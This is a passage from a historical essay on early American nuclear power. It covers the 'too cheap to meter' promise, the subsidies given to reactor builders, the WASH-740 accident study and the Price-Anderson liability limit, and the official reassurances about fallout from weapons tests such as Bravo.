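Strauss's comparison with water on *Meet the Press* supports Terzic's reading, and TIME's *Nation*, looking back after 22 years of commercial nuclear power, also took the promise to mean a low monthly charge for unlimited use. But Terzic's percentages are assumptions, and a flat charge can still be large. Customers paying a flat charge would have little reason to switch anything off. They would use more at the busiest hours, and the utility would have to build more power stations, which are the expensive part of nuclear electricity. Even New York, which could add water customers more cheaply than a utility can add reactors, began metering water in the 1980s.

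### What the engineers had already worked out

Specialists had been saying for years that atomic power would be expensive. In 1951 C. G. Suits, the director of research at General Electric, wrote in the journal *Nucleonics* that it was "expensive power, not cheap power", and likely to stay unattractive for a long time. He added that talk of the atom lifting the burden of toil would draw "loud guffaws" in some of the laboratories working on it. Suits had no obvious reason to disparage atomic power, since his company operated the Hanford reactors for the government and hoped to sell more. Charles Thomas of Monsanto had made much the same judgment in 1950, when he counted on plutonium sales to cover the losses on his electricity.

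Makhijani, who quotes Suits, says that several government and company studies had reached similar conclusions by 1954 and that none had found nuclear power would be cheap. A defence of the industry in Physics Today agrees that the industry always expected difficulty competing with fossil fuels, citing a 1954 analysis by Theodore Stern, later a senior executive at Westinghouse.

Critics and defenders broadly agree about what the engineers expected but disagree about Strauss. Makhijani describes the promises of these years as sliding into propaganda that the government knew was false. Wellock thinks Strauss was speaking for himself. The radio interview supports Wellock's view, because Strauss went further than he needed to and said he hoped to live to see the day. But his sincerity only partly excuses him, because he headed an agency whose own evaluations were more sober than his speech.

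Many of the sceptics did expect atomic power to become competitive eventually. In 1952 a presidential commission on raw materials under William Paley warned that world shortages of fossil fuels might become serious as early as 1975. The commission admitted that the cost of atomic power was uncertain but urged the government to develop it anyway. Mazuzan and Walker report that witnesses at the Joint Committee's hearings in 1953 made the same case. They thought that coal and oil would become more expensive and reactors cheaper, until atomic power cost less. This hope was much more modest than Strauss's, and a careful planner could act on it.

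### Paying companies to build

Eisenhower signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 on 30 August, seventeen days before the dinner. The act let private companies own reactors, though the government kept ownership of the fuel. Companies wanted to take part but not to carry the full cost. Most witnesses at the 1953 hearings had said power reactors would need government help. Alfred Iddles, president of the boiler maker Babcock and Wilcox, told the Joint Committee in 1954 that the terms had to be "sufficiently attractive for investment of private capital".

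The AEC responded in January 1955 with the Power Demonstration Reactor Program. It invited companies to propose plants and offered them free research in its own laboratories, contracts that paid for some of their research, and a waiver of rent for up to seven years on the nuclear fuel, which they could only lease. The lease charges worried the commissioners. In AEC minutes that ICAAD holds, Commissioner Willard Libby warned Strauss that the agency would need the budget office's agreement before it could waive or reduce the charges for commercial reactors.

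In April 1955 Strauss announced that four groups had proposed stations with a combined output of 455,000 kilowatts. The groups would pay 80 to 90 percent of the cost and the AEC would pay the rest, according to *Atom Power Plants*, a New Zealand newspaper report on Papers Past. Strauss called the proposals proof that industry was ready to risk its money, but they also showed that most of these companies wanted the government to share the risk. By early 1957 the AEC had opened a third round of invitations. The first two rounds accounted for seven prototype plants, according to an official status report, also at ICAAD.

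Some utilities went ahead without direct subsidy. In May 1956 the AEC gave Consolidated Edison a permit for a $55 million station on the Hudson, about 24 miles north of New York City, and Commonwealth Edison a permit for a $45 million station southwest of Chicago, according to Papers Past's *Private Atom Power Stations In U.S*. The ICAAD status report lists eight private groups that were building or planning plants without direct subsidy.

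A utility might spend its own money on a plant that it expected to produce expensive electricity because the experience could be valuable if atomic power later became competitive. Private utilities also had reason to fear that the government would build the reactors itself and sell the power, as a 1956 bill sponsored by Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee and Representative Chet Holifield proposed.

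Strauss opposed the idea. In Papers Past's *Development of Atom Power*, a report of a speech he gave in Pittsburgh that June, he called it foolish to start an all-out building programme just to stay ahead of the Soviet Union in a "kilowatt race". The House of Representatives rejected the Gore–Holifield bill the next month. Strauss seems to have cared more about keeping the industry in private hands, though someone who believed that almost free electricity was close might have welcomed a crash programme to get it sooner. He would not spend public money freely even to win the race that his fellow commissioner Thomas Murray had described in 1953.

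Members of Congress kept complaining that the AEC was too slow. Strauss answered them while dedicating an experimental reactor near Los Angeles, which had cost $17 million and would supply 6,500 kilowatts. TIME's *Atomic Energy* reported him saying that existing plans would put $1 billion into 18 or 20 nuclear plants by the mid-1960s. At a cost of at least $50 million each, plants that were supposed to make electricity almost free would be expensive to build.

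The demonstration plants were small and varied. *Power Reactor Demonstration Program*, an encyclopedia article, lists reactors cooled by ordinary water, liquid sodium or organic fluids, with outputs from 22 to 180 megawatts. The Yankee plant in Massachusetts opened in 1961 and ran for three decades. Four others, at Hallam, Piqua, Elk River and Pathfinder, had closed for good by 1970. An experimental programme should produce some failures, and these helped utilities see which designs to avoid. But none of the plants showed that a large reactor could produce electricity more cheaply than coal.

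### The orders of the 1960s and what followed

The commercial breakthrough came from the manufacturers. In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build a complete plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price that the utility judged competitive with coal. Westinghouse made similar offers. American utilities ordered about fifty reactors in 1966 and 1967, most of them far larger than any then running. They needed new power stations of some kind because demand for electricity was growing by about 7 percent a year, according to Science for the People's *The Dollars and Cents of Nuclear Power*. At that rate, demand nearly doubles every ten years.

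The manufacturers lost heavily on the fixed-price plants and soon stopped offering them. After that, utilities and their customers bore the risk of overruns, which were very large. *The vexing history of nuclear reactor costs*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, draws on figures from the federal Energy Information Administration. It found that the last group of reactors in this building wave cost seven times what planners had projected for the first group. Because the ratio compares different plants, it reflects changes in design and safety requirements as well as bad forecasting. Utilities also tended not to adjust their figures for inflation, which made the trend harder to see while there was still time to act on it.

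Interest rates rose in the 1970s, demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast, and many utilities gave up on new reactors. Makhijani and Saleska (1996), in *The Nuclear Power Deception*, count 121 reactors cancelled after 1974, at a cost of about $44.4 billion in 1990 dollars, or some $370 million each. In 1985 *Forbes* called the American nuclear programme "the largest managerial disaster in business history", a verdict repeated in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Cheap dreams, expensive realities*.

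Recent nuclear projects in the United States and Britain have continued to run far over budget. Georgia Power and its partners finished two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in 2023 and 2024 for about $35 billion, against an original estimate of $14 billion. In January 2024 the French company EDF put the cost of its two reactors at Hinkley Point in England at £31 billion to £34 billion in 2015 prices, up from £18 billion when the British government approved them in 2016. South Korea has done much better by building similar reactors repeatedly, and its reported construction costs fell somewhat over several decades. Large overruns are therefore not inevitable, but even South Korea still meters household electricity.

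### Who believed it

James Ramey, who ran the Joint Committee's staff in the later 1950s and then became an AEC commissioner, said that "nobody took Strauss' statement very seriously". Wellock thinks Ramey was probably right about specialists. But newspaper readers had Laurence's articles and no cost studies to compare them with, and it is impossible to say how many believed him.

The phrase does not appear to have changed any decision. Congress had already passed the 1954 Act. The AEC then offered subsidies to companies that doubted they could make money, and those companies would not have needed subsidies if they had believed Strauss. In the 1960s, utilities responded to actual prices from manufacturers. The more modest belief that nuclear power would one day be cheaper than coal mattered far more, because it justified the subsidies and later helped persuade utilities to order large plants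 before anyone had run one of that size.

The promise of cheap power also drew scrutiny almost immediately from utility executives. They knew what went into an electricity bill, did not answer to the AEC, and would lose money if they believed a bad forecast. People living near a reactor or downwind of a weapons test had as much reason to question what officials told them, but they had much less information.

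The poor economics may have mattered more for safety than Strauss's optimism. A company that expects to lose money on a reactor has a strong reason to resist a costly safety requirement or a remote site. The AEC needed such companies to volunteer to build reactors, and under the 1954 Act it also decided how safe those reactors had to be.

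## The 1957 accident study and the law that limited liability

The companies the AEC wanted to build reactors asked early on who would pay if one failed. At the hearings on the 1954 Act, Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic products division, told the Joint Committee that business had never faced such a large liability problem. One accident could cost more than the total assets of the company that caused it or of its insurer. According to Mazuzan and Walker, he wanted private insurers to cover as much as they could and the government to cover the rest.

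The question of liability had not come up under the government monopoly, because the government bore its own losses. Congress left it out of the 1954 Act, partly because nobody had the data and partly because no private reactor would start running for years. The Act did protect the government by requiring companies that leased its nuclear fuel to accept that the United States would not pay for any damage the fuel caused.

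### What the insurers would cover

More executives raised the problem at the Joint Committee's hearings in early 1955. C. G. Suits of General Electric, who had written in 1951 that atomic power would be expensive, now testified for the National Association of Manufacturers. He said that careful design and siting could make a serious accident less likely but never impossible. Representative Chet Holifield was irritated, and recalled that the same industrial groups had "beat tom-toms" and placed magazine articles saying it was time for private industry to take over. Now, he said, they were "suddenly becoming a little coy" and wanted the government to help.

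Holifield wanted the government to build reactors itself, so the companies' hesitation suited his argument. But the companies were not necessarily being insincere, because an executive can believe that an accident is very unlikely and still refuse to stake the whole company on it.

In March 1955 the AEC gave ten fire and casualty insurance executives clearance to study its records and visit its plants. This Insurance Study Group reported in June that the possible catastrophe, "although remote", was more serious than anything then known in industry. Its members worried most about claims from people and businesses outside the plant. Because insurers would have to pay if a reactor failed, they wanted someone other than its owner to check its safety. They thought it "absolutely necessary" that the Safeguards Committee, the AEC's outside panel of reactor-safety experts, or a similar body continue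 its work, and that strict safety standards be a condition of every licence.

By October the insurers thought they could offer $25 million of liability cover per plant. No single company could risk that much, so they formed three pools, in which each member took a small share of the risk on every plant. By May 1956 the pools could offer about $60 million to $65 million per plant. No other American industry had ever been able to buy more than $15 million. The insurers regarded any liability beyond what the pools could offer as somebody else's responsibility.

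The utilities became less willing to proceed without insurance as their plants came closer to operation. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison, had said that the lack of insurance would not hold up his company's station on the Hudson. In March 1956 he said that he would build it but would not load the fuel until someone solved the insurance problem. Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric said that insurers needed operating experience to judge the risk, but companies could not operate reactors without protection. A panel appointed by the Joint Committee was less worried. It reported in January 1956 that there were still two or three years to learn more, and called federal insurance "a threat to private atomic enterprise, not a benefit".

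### A ceiling chosen before the accident study

Senator Clinton Anderson of New Mexico, then chairman of the Joint Committee, had once run an insurance agency. In the spring of 1956 he proposed that the government pay for up to $500 million of damage per accident, on top of the private insurance. James Ramey, the committee's staff director, had suggested the figure because it was halfway between zero and a billion dollars. Anderson thought a budget-conscious Congress would accept it.

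The AEC wanted no ceiling. Its staff argued that any figure would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation. But Commissioner Willard Libby weakened that case in May by testifying that the worst accident at a reactor producing 100,000 kilowatts of heat would cause property damage of $50 million to $200 million. Anderson asked why $500 million would not be enough.

Libby's figures were for heat, and a power station turns only part of its heat into electricity. In June the AEC's general manager, Kenneth Fields, sent the committee new estimates, assuming four kilowatts of heat for each kilowatt of electricity. At a station producing 200,000 kilowatts of electricity, the damage could reach $900 million. Commonwealth Edison was planning a station of that size, called Dresden, near Chicago. The committee still kept its $500 million limit.

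Confidence that accidents were unlikely made the bill easier to support. Anderson reasoned that if the hazard was small, the government could take it on without endangering its credit. Senator Henry Jackson reminded him that a low chance of an accident did not mean the damage would be small.

Democratic leaders declined to bring up the insurance bill that July after losing the House vote on the Gore–Holifield bill for government-built reactors. The delay gave the AEC time to produce a comprehensive estimate of accident damage, which Anderson had requested that month.

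### The accident study, WASH-740

The AEC gave the work to its Brookhaven laboratory, where Kenneth Downes, an engineer and physicist, led the project. Harold Price, the AEC's head of civilian licensing, and his deputy warned beforehand that, with so little information on many crucial points, the researchers could do little more than "make intelligent guesses". The AEC published the study in March 1957 as *Theoretical possibilities and consequences of major accidents in large nuclear power plants*, and people soon called it WASH-740, after its document number. Its subtitle describes the accidents as "theoretically possible but highly improbable".

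Downes's group imagined a reactor producing 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. The Atomic Energy Commission's abstract gives the reactor's heat output as 500 megawatts. The reactor stood inside a pressure-resistant containment building near a large body of water, about 30 miles from a major city and 2,000 feet from the site boundary. It had been running for 180 days, long enough to build up nearly its full stock of fission products, the radioactive fragments of split atoms.

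The group then considered three accidents. In the mildest, fission products escaped from the core but the containment building held them all. Nobody outside was likely to be hurt, and the public's losses came from evacuation and land that people temporarily could not use. In the second, the radioactive gases and iodine escaped into the air along with 1 percent of the strontium. This release could kill between 2 and 900 people and injure between 10 and 13,000.

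In the worst accident the group considered, half of the fission products escaped. The group estimated that this would kill between 0 and 3,400 people, injure between 0 and 43,000, and cause between $500,000 and about $7 billion in property damage. The ranges are wide because the group calculated the effects for dry and rainy weather, day and night, and two sizes of radioactive particle. Where the data were poor, the researchers usually chose pessimistic values, but they warned that some weather conditions could cause more damage than their worst case.

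The likelihood of such an accident was much harder to estimate. Reactors had a good safety record, but too few had run for long enough to support a statistical estimate. Some of the experts the group consulted thought the calculation was impossible, and others feared that any number would suggest more confidence than they had. A few were willing to guess. They put the chance of serious core damage, with nothing escaping from the reactor vessel, at between one in 100 and one in 10,000 per reactor per year. For a large release outside the containment building, they guessed between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The report said these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

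Multiplying a reactor's yearly chance of a large release by the worst-case damage of $7 billion gives a rough average annual loss. That loss is $70,000 if the chance is one in 100,000, and $7 if it is one in a billion. Even $70,000 would have been a modest annual expense for a $45 million station like Dresden. But the actual loss would be zero in nearly every year and could be more than 150 times the price of the station in the year of an accident, which is why McCune thought that no company could carry the risk alone.

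The high estimate of $70,000 is also somewhat pessimistic, because it assumes that every large release would happen in the worst weather. More importantly, the experts' highest guess at the odds was 10,000 times their lowest. Readers could therefore learn very little from the odds about how much protection the public needed, though they could learn a good deal from the damage estimates.

Downes's group used the highest guess to estimate the risk to individuals. If 100 reactors were running and each large accident killed 3,000 people, accidents would kill three people a year on average. In a country of about 170 million, each person would have roughly a one in 50 million chance of dying in a reactor accident in a given year. The group compared this with a one in 5,000 chance of dying in a car accident.

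The month before the report came out, the insurers quoted annual premiums of $250,000 for Dresden and $130,000 for the Yankee plant in Massachusetts. If Dresden's policy covered $60 million, the average payout for large releases would be $600 a year, even at the experts' highest odds. Dresden's premium was more than 400 times that. It also had to cover smaller accidents and expenses, and the pools promised to return much of the money after ten years if they had no sizable losses. Still, the insurers were clearly unwilling to rely on the experts' odds when their own money was at stake.

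### How the Price-Anderson Act worked

Libby called WASH-740 the best study anyone could prepare at the time. Strauss presented it to the Joint Committee on 25 March and stressed that experts thought a major accident exceedingly unlikely. The next day McCune told the committee that General Electric would stop work on Dresden if Congress did not pass the insurance bill during that session. The company's civilian atomic contracts all allowed it to stop work if it could not get liability protection.

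In the House, Holifield spoke against the bill, citing the $7 billion figure, but so few members attended that the leadership had trouble keeping a quorum. The bill passed easily on a voice vote. Eisenhower signed it on 2 September 1957, and it became known as the Price-Anderson Act, after Anderson and Representative Melvin Price of Illinois.

The Act required the owner of a large reactor to buy as much liability insurance as the private market offered, initially about $60 million. In return for an annual fee from the owner, the government promised to pay for damage above that amount, up to another $500 million. No one was liable for more than the combined $560 million. If claims exceeded the limit, a court could divide the money among the victims, and Congress could add more. The same protection covered the companies that designed, built and supplied the reactor.

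If an accident caused $100 million of damage, for example, the insurers would pay $60 million and the government $40 million. In the worst accident in WASH-740, the $560 million would cover only 8 percent of the $7 billion in property damage. A family that lost a $10,000 house would get $800 if the court divided the money in proportion to losses, and less once injured people made their claims.

Anderson used the bill to change how the AEC licensed reactors. He had objected when the agency approved a fast-breeder reactor, a type designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, near Detroit despite doubts in the Safeguards Committee. His amendments made the Safeguards Committee permanent by law, required it to publish its reports on power reactors, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC disliked these changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance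 programme. Representatives of two of the insurance pools supported the changes. Holifield also proposed barring the AEC from licensing a reactor if the Safeguards Committee objected, but the House voted the proposal down.

Congress gave the safety panel legal standing 27 months after the insurers said, in June 1955, that such a panel was essential. The new law made it harder for the AEC to ignore the panel quietly, although the agency could still overrule it.

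### The update that the AEC did not publish

The Act covered reactors that the AEC licensed over the next ten years. In 1964, as Congress prepared to consider an extension, the AEC asked Brookhaven to update WASH-740. By then, utilities were planning reactors that would be several times larger than the one in the original study and hold far more radioactive material.

Brookhaven's new worst case was about 45,000 deaths, roughly 13 times the earlier figure. The researchers said such an accident might affect an area the size of Pennsylvania. They had assumed the containment building failed completely, and they still could not reliably estimate how unlikely that was.

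The AEC never issued the update. In 1965 its chairman, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, wrote to the Joint Committee that a major accident now seemed less likely than in 1957 but could do more damage. He left out the casualty estimates, and Congress extended the Act later that year. The AEC released the working papers only in 1973, after critics of nuclear power threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

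The papers showed that officials had discussed how publication might affect the nuclear industry, so the update is unusually direct evidence that the government held back bad news to protect atomic power. The AEC also had a technical reason for caution, since a casualty figure without a credible probability could mislead people. But it had published such a figure in 1957, with the uncertainty clearly stated, and could have done so again.

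In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had replaced the AEC as regulator that year, published a much more detailed estimate, the Reactor Safety Study. It concluded that other kinds of disaster, taken together, were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people than accidents at 100 nuclear plants. That comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later deaths from cancer. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary, after outside reviewers found that the study had understated the uncertainties. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

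### Did the law remove a check on risk?

Holifield's main objection to the Act was that it would encourage companies to take undue risks with public safety. He thought that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not fully cover reactors, Congress should not force the public to do so.

The effect is clearest in the choice of a site. Suppose the worst accident would cause $100 million of damage at a remote site and $7 billion near a city. A company liable for all the damage would have a strong reason to choose the remote site. Under the Act it would have much less reason, because the government would pay for some of the extra damage and the victims would bear the rest. Insurers did adjust their premiums for location and containment, so the company still had some incentive to be careful, but those premiums reflected only the first $60 million or so of damage.

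The Act probably weakened this incentive less than it appears. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so a small utility already had limited liability in practice. General Electric had much more to lose and sold equipment to several plants, which may explain why it pushed so hard for the law.

It is also unclear what would have happened without the Act. If General Electric meant what it said, private companies would have built very few reactors, and the country would have had to wait or let the government build them at isolated sites, as Holifield wanted. But the companies may have been exaggerating. After the bill stalled in 1956, Strauss told his fellow commissioners that industry representatives had assured him the delay would not hold up their reactor programmes.

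The need for insurance also forced officials to say how bad an accident could be. Anderson asked for the study because he was preparing the insurance bill, and without that bill the AEC might not have published a damage estimate for years. It released the $7 billion figure two months after Disney's television programme about the friendly atom, and Holifield could quote it in the House. Congress still kept the ceiling that Ramey had suggested a year earlier, even though the AEC's own study showed that it might cover less than a tenth of the damage.

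So both descriptions of the law are partly right, but the AEC's failure to publish the 1965 update suggests that losing the market check was the more lasting effect. In 1957 the AEC needed Congress to create the insurance programme, and Anderson could demand a study and safety reforms in return. By 1965 the programme already protected the companies, so the AEC could get an extension without publishing its latest estimate.

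### The Act today

Congress has extended the Act several times, most recently to the end of 2065, and most of the money for accidents at large reactors now comes from the industry instead of the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each site must carry $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a 5 percent surcharge. That makes about $16.3 billion available for one accident. In the mid-2000s, the total was about $10.7 billion, with 103 reactors, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*.

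The law limits what owners pay to $24.7 million per reactor per year, so collecting their full shares could take more than six years. If damages exceeded $16.3 billion, Congress would again have to decide whether victims should get more.

Consumer prices have risen about elevenfold since 1957, so WASH-740's worst case would now be roughly $80 billion. The fund would cover about 20 percent of that, up from 8 percent. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, which involved three reactors, has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the law would limit liability for a similar accident at an American site to $47.8 billion, because it would count each reactor separately.

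No American accident has come close to these limits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts claims and legal costs paid after Three Mile Island at about $71 million, roughly half of the private insurance then available. Insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses before any court had ruled. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54* cites quick payment, a single court for all claims and low cost to taxpayers as the Act's main benefits. Critics still regard the ceiling as a subsidy, because the industry does not have to insure against the worst accidents.

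The ceiling limits how much companies can owe, but courts must still decide when a company is liable. In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that allows people in some states to sue under state standards of care even if a company followed federal radiation rules. According to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026), three other federal appeals courts protect companies that complied with the federal rules. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five such courts and warns that the uncertainty could discourage investment in nuclear power.

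Congress has never raised the original $560 million limit for reactors that produce less than 100 megawatts of electricity, so inflation has reduced its value by about 90 percent. The limit could matter more as companies try to sell small reactors. NuScale Power has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, which together would produce 462 megawatts, more than twice the planned output of Dresden. Under the rules in force in early 2025, one private policy of at most $74 million would cover the whole plant, and the government would pay for further damage only up to the $560 million limit.

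## Fallout from weapons tests and the official reassurances

When the AEC published its $7 billion accident estimate in March 1957, no American power reactor had hurt anyone living nearby, but fallout from American weapons tests had burned people in the Pacific. Fallout was also settling on pastures across the Northern Hemisphere. The AEC made the bombs, helped to run the tests, measured the fallout and told the public how much of it was safe. People under a test cloud could not refuse the risk the way a utility could by declining to load its reactor without insurance.

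The AEC had already had trouble at its Nevada test site. On 19 May 1953 a bomb spread radioactive particles more than a hundred miles. The agency told the people of St. George, Utah, to stay indoors and stopped traffic to check for contamination. Sheep farmers in southern Utah reported unusually heavy losses that spring. In January 1954 the AEC announced that it could not attribute the deaths to radiation. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the agency did not mention the doubts of some scientists who had worked on the inquiry into the deaths.

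### The Bravo test

On 1 March 1954 a joint military and civilian task force set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, on a reef at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, which the United States governed as a United Nations trust territory. The planners expected a yield of about 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a collection of declassified papers. That was about a thousand times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

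The usual explanation for the error involves the bomb's fuel, lithium deuteride. About 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6. When lithium-6 absorbs a neutron, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* explains that the designers did not realise how much this fuel would add to the explosion. Most physicists think the rest of the lithium, which the designers had expected to do little, also produced tritium. The National Security Archive cautions that the exact reason for the error is still classified.

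The fireball touched the reef and carried huge amounts of pulverised coral into the cloud, where it mixed with radioactive material and fell back as ash. The fallout heavily contaminated a strip about 220 miles long and up to 40 miles wide. The Soviet Union's 50-megaton test of October 1961 caused far less local fallout because its fireball did not reach the ground.

The ash fell on 236 islanders, 28 American servicemen at a weather station and 23 Japanese fishermen. The task force calculated that people on Rongelap, about 100 nautical miles from the explosion, had received 100 to 130 roentgens of radiation. The limit for AEC personnel was 3.9. The Americans did not evacuate Rongelap and Utirik until two days after the test. *Castle Bravo*, a history for the Defense Department (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), puts the number of overexposed residents at about 665, so most of them were not evacuated.

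The fishermen's boat, the Lucky Dragon, was 80 to 90 miles from the explosion. The crew reached port two weeks later with burns, nausea and hair loss, and the test became world news. Researchers later estimated their exposure at about 290 roentgens. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September. Mazuzan and Walker think he probably died of hepatitis from a blood transfusion, which he had needed because of his radiation sickness. In January 1955 the United States paid Japan $2 million for losses caused by Bravo and other tests.

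### What Strauss told the public

Lewis Strauss visited the Pacific that month and reported to the press on 31 March. He said the yield had been "about double" the estimate, that the test had never been out of control, and that the wind had shifted. In his prepared text, *Statement by Lewis L. Strauss* (1954), he added that the islanders had seemed "well and happy" and that the medical staff expected no illness. He attributed the fishermen's skin lesions to chemicals in the coral rather than radioactivity, and said their boat must have been "well within the danger area".

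The boat had been 14 miles outside that area, according to the National Security Archive. The Archive also cites a later government study that attributed the local fallout to the way the explosion threw up debris, rather than a shift in the wind. Strauss may not have known either fact at the time, but he had better information about the islanders. Two members of the Joint Committee had visited them in mid-March and reported that some had received much more radiation than the rules allowed for workers. Navy doctors were treating many of the Rongelap people for skin burns and hair loss. The doctors were also studying the islanders under Project 4.1, a secret programme which staff could discuss only with people who had a "need to know", according to the Archive.

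Strauss's attempt to calm people did not entirely work. When a reporter asked how powerful a hydrogen bomb could be, he answered that one could be made large enough to destroy any city, and that answer became the news. He ended his prepared statement by saying that progress on the hydrogen bomb should soon leave the country freer to emphasise peaceful uses of atomic power, and that the people who took part in the tests would have the satisfaction of having "hastened that day".

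Strauss developed this idea on 19 April in a speech to the Los Angeles World Affairs Council. *Remarks Prepared by Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1954) divides Eisenhower's United Nations address into a warning about nuclear war and an offer of peaceful cooperation. Strauss complained that the public had welcomed the offer and overlooked the warning, which he said the Pacific tests had now "effectively dramatized". He then said an international atomic agency would speed up peaceful uses everywhere, increase the food supply and prolong people's useful lives.

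Strauss was careful about the benefits. He warned that the agency would not solve the struggle for daily bread in a year or turn deserts into meadows on any fixed timetable, a much more restrained forecast than the one he gave the science writers that September. But he described the danger only in terms of war. People could use atomic energy to enrich their lives "incalculably", he said, or they could wreck much of what they had inherited. He did not mention fallout, or the islanders and fishermen it had just injured in peacetime.

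### Strontium in bones and iodine in milk

Most fallout loses its radioactivity quickly. Two fission products caused particular concern because the body absorbs them as it would nutrients it needs.

Strontium-90 is chemically similar to calcium. It settles on grass, cows eat the grass, people drink the milk, and some of the strontium ends up in their bones. There it irradiates the bone and the marrow, which makes blood cells, and can cause bone cancer and leukaemia. It loses half of its radioactivity about every 28 years. Growing children take up more of it because they are building bone.

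Iodine-131 collects in the thyroid, a gland in the neck that needs iodine to make hormones, and can cause thyroid cancer. Its half-life is only eight days, but fresh milk can travel from a pasture to a child sooner than that. Radiation dose depends on the energy absorbed per gram of tissue. An infant's thyroid weighs roughly 2 grams and an adult's about 20, so the same amount of iodine-131 would give the infant's thyroid about ten times the dose.

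The short half-life also makes iodine-131 fairly easy to avoid. If a dairy turns contaminated milk into cheese and stores it for 40 days, or five half-lives, only about 3 percent of the iodine-131 remains. Storage barely reduces strontium-90, which decays much more slowly.

### Project Sunshine and the report of February 1955

The AEC understood the strontium problem before Bravo. In 1953, after studying the effects of a nuclear war, it concluded that strontium-90 was "critical in the determination of hazardous long-range effects". That summer it began Project Sunshine, a secret effort to measure strontium-90 around the world in soil, food and human bone. The chemist Willard Libby helped lead the work and joined the Commission in 1954.

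The researchers especially wanted the bones of children and stillborn babies, and they often obtained them without telling the families why. In January 1955 Libby told a closed meeting that anyone good at "body snatching" would be serving the country, according to a transcript the government released in the 1990s.

A month later, on 15 February, the AEC published its first substantial public report on fallout. It described the large area that a hydrogen bomb could contaminate and advised people how to take shelter. It also assured Americans that weapons tests did not expose them to significant radiation, and argued that the small risk was worth taking for national security. Mazuzan and Walker found that Strauss had wanted to publish the report earlier, but that other officials, particularly Secretary of State Dulles, held it back. By the time it appeared, the physicist Ralph Lapp had already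 worked out Bravo's fallout pattern from Japanese data and one of Libby's speeches.

In February 1957, Laurence Kulp of Columbia University and two colleagues published the Sunshine bone measurements in *Science*. The worldwide average for strontium-90 was about one ten-thousandth of the limit for radiation workers, though young children had several times more than adults. These results did not show that the AEC's reassurance was a lie, but the AEC knew that levels would rise if testing continued, and it did not know how much harm a small dose could do. Mazuzan and Walker criticise the "air of certainty" in its public statements. That seems fair, because the effort officials put into collecting bones suggests they were not confident that strontium-90 was harmless.

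### The academy's report and the hearings of 1957

Early in 1955, Strauss himself, sure that the AEC was right, asked the National Academy of Sciences for the first major outside review, a study of the effects of radiation. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the study, and the academy recruited more than a hundred scientists, mostly from universities.

Committees of the National Academy of Sciences reported on 12 June 1956 that fallout so far was not a major health hazard and gave Americans much less radiation than X-rays or natural sources did. They were more worried about heredity. Even small doses cause some mutations in reproductive cells, and the damage accumulates, so a population could suffer for generations without anyone noticing at first. The committees wanted people to keep all exposure as low as possible because the doses were "all bad" genetically.

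Strauss praised the report, and the AEC's medical director thought his agency could accept it. Newspapers concentrated on the dangers, and some patients began refusing X-rays they needed. The report emphasized hereditary damage, but later studies of the children of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors have found no clear increase in inherited disease, and cancer turned out to be the greater concern.

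At hearings that Representative Chet Holifield held for the Joint Committee in May and June 1957, scientists disagreed about whether small doses of radiation could cause cancer. Some thought there was a threshold dose below which radiation did no harm to the person exposed. Others thought the risk was proportional to the dose, however small. The dispute was important because fallout gave tiny doses to almost everyone. If the risk was proportional, a test series that raised each person's chance of a fatal cancer by one in a million would give no individual much reason to worry, but it would cause about 2,800 deaths among the world's 2.8 billion people. If the doses were below a threshold, it would cause none.

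Libby compared the risk from fallout with everyday risks. The geneticist A. H. Sturtevant replied that people choose to drive or swim, but nobody had agreed to be exposed to fallout, and that a very small risk to each person could still harm many people. Lapp read out some of the AEC's more careless statements, including one official's claim that fallout would have to increase "by a million" to cause harm.

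The physicist Walter Selove, representing the Federation of American Scientists, thought an agency that developed weapons would tend to understate the harm from testing them. He asked for an independent group to judge the evidence. Holifield came to a similar view and wrote afterwards that the AEC's party line on fallout was to "play it down". Holifield had pushed for the hydrogen bomb, which makes his criticism more persuasive.

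By then about half of Americans considered fallout a real danger. Nearly 2,000 American scientists signed the chemist Linus Pauling's petition to end nuclear tests. Strauss told Eisenhower that the protests had at least the "earmarks of organization", and the president repeated the charge to the press.

### The promise of a clean bomb

On 24 June 1957, while American diplomats in London were discussing limits on testing, Strauss brought Ernest Lawrence, Edward Teller and Mark Mills from the AEC's weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to see Eisenhower. The scientists told the president that with a few more years of tests they could make weapons with almost no fallout, and that such explosives could also be used for peaceful work such as excavation. Two days later Eisenhower told reporters that the scientists wanted four or five years to produce "an absolutely clean bomb".

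The idea was physically sound because fission creates strontium-90, iodine-131 and most of the other dangerous substances in fallout, while fusion creates far fewer. A 10-megaton bomb that gets half its energy from fission leaves the radioactive debris of 5 megatons of fission, but one that gets only 5 percent from fission leaves the debris of half a megaton. Designers could reduce the fission share by replacing a bomb's uranium casing with lead or another material that does not split. In 1956 they had already tested a device that got about 95 percent of its yield from fusion.

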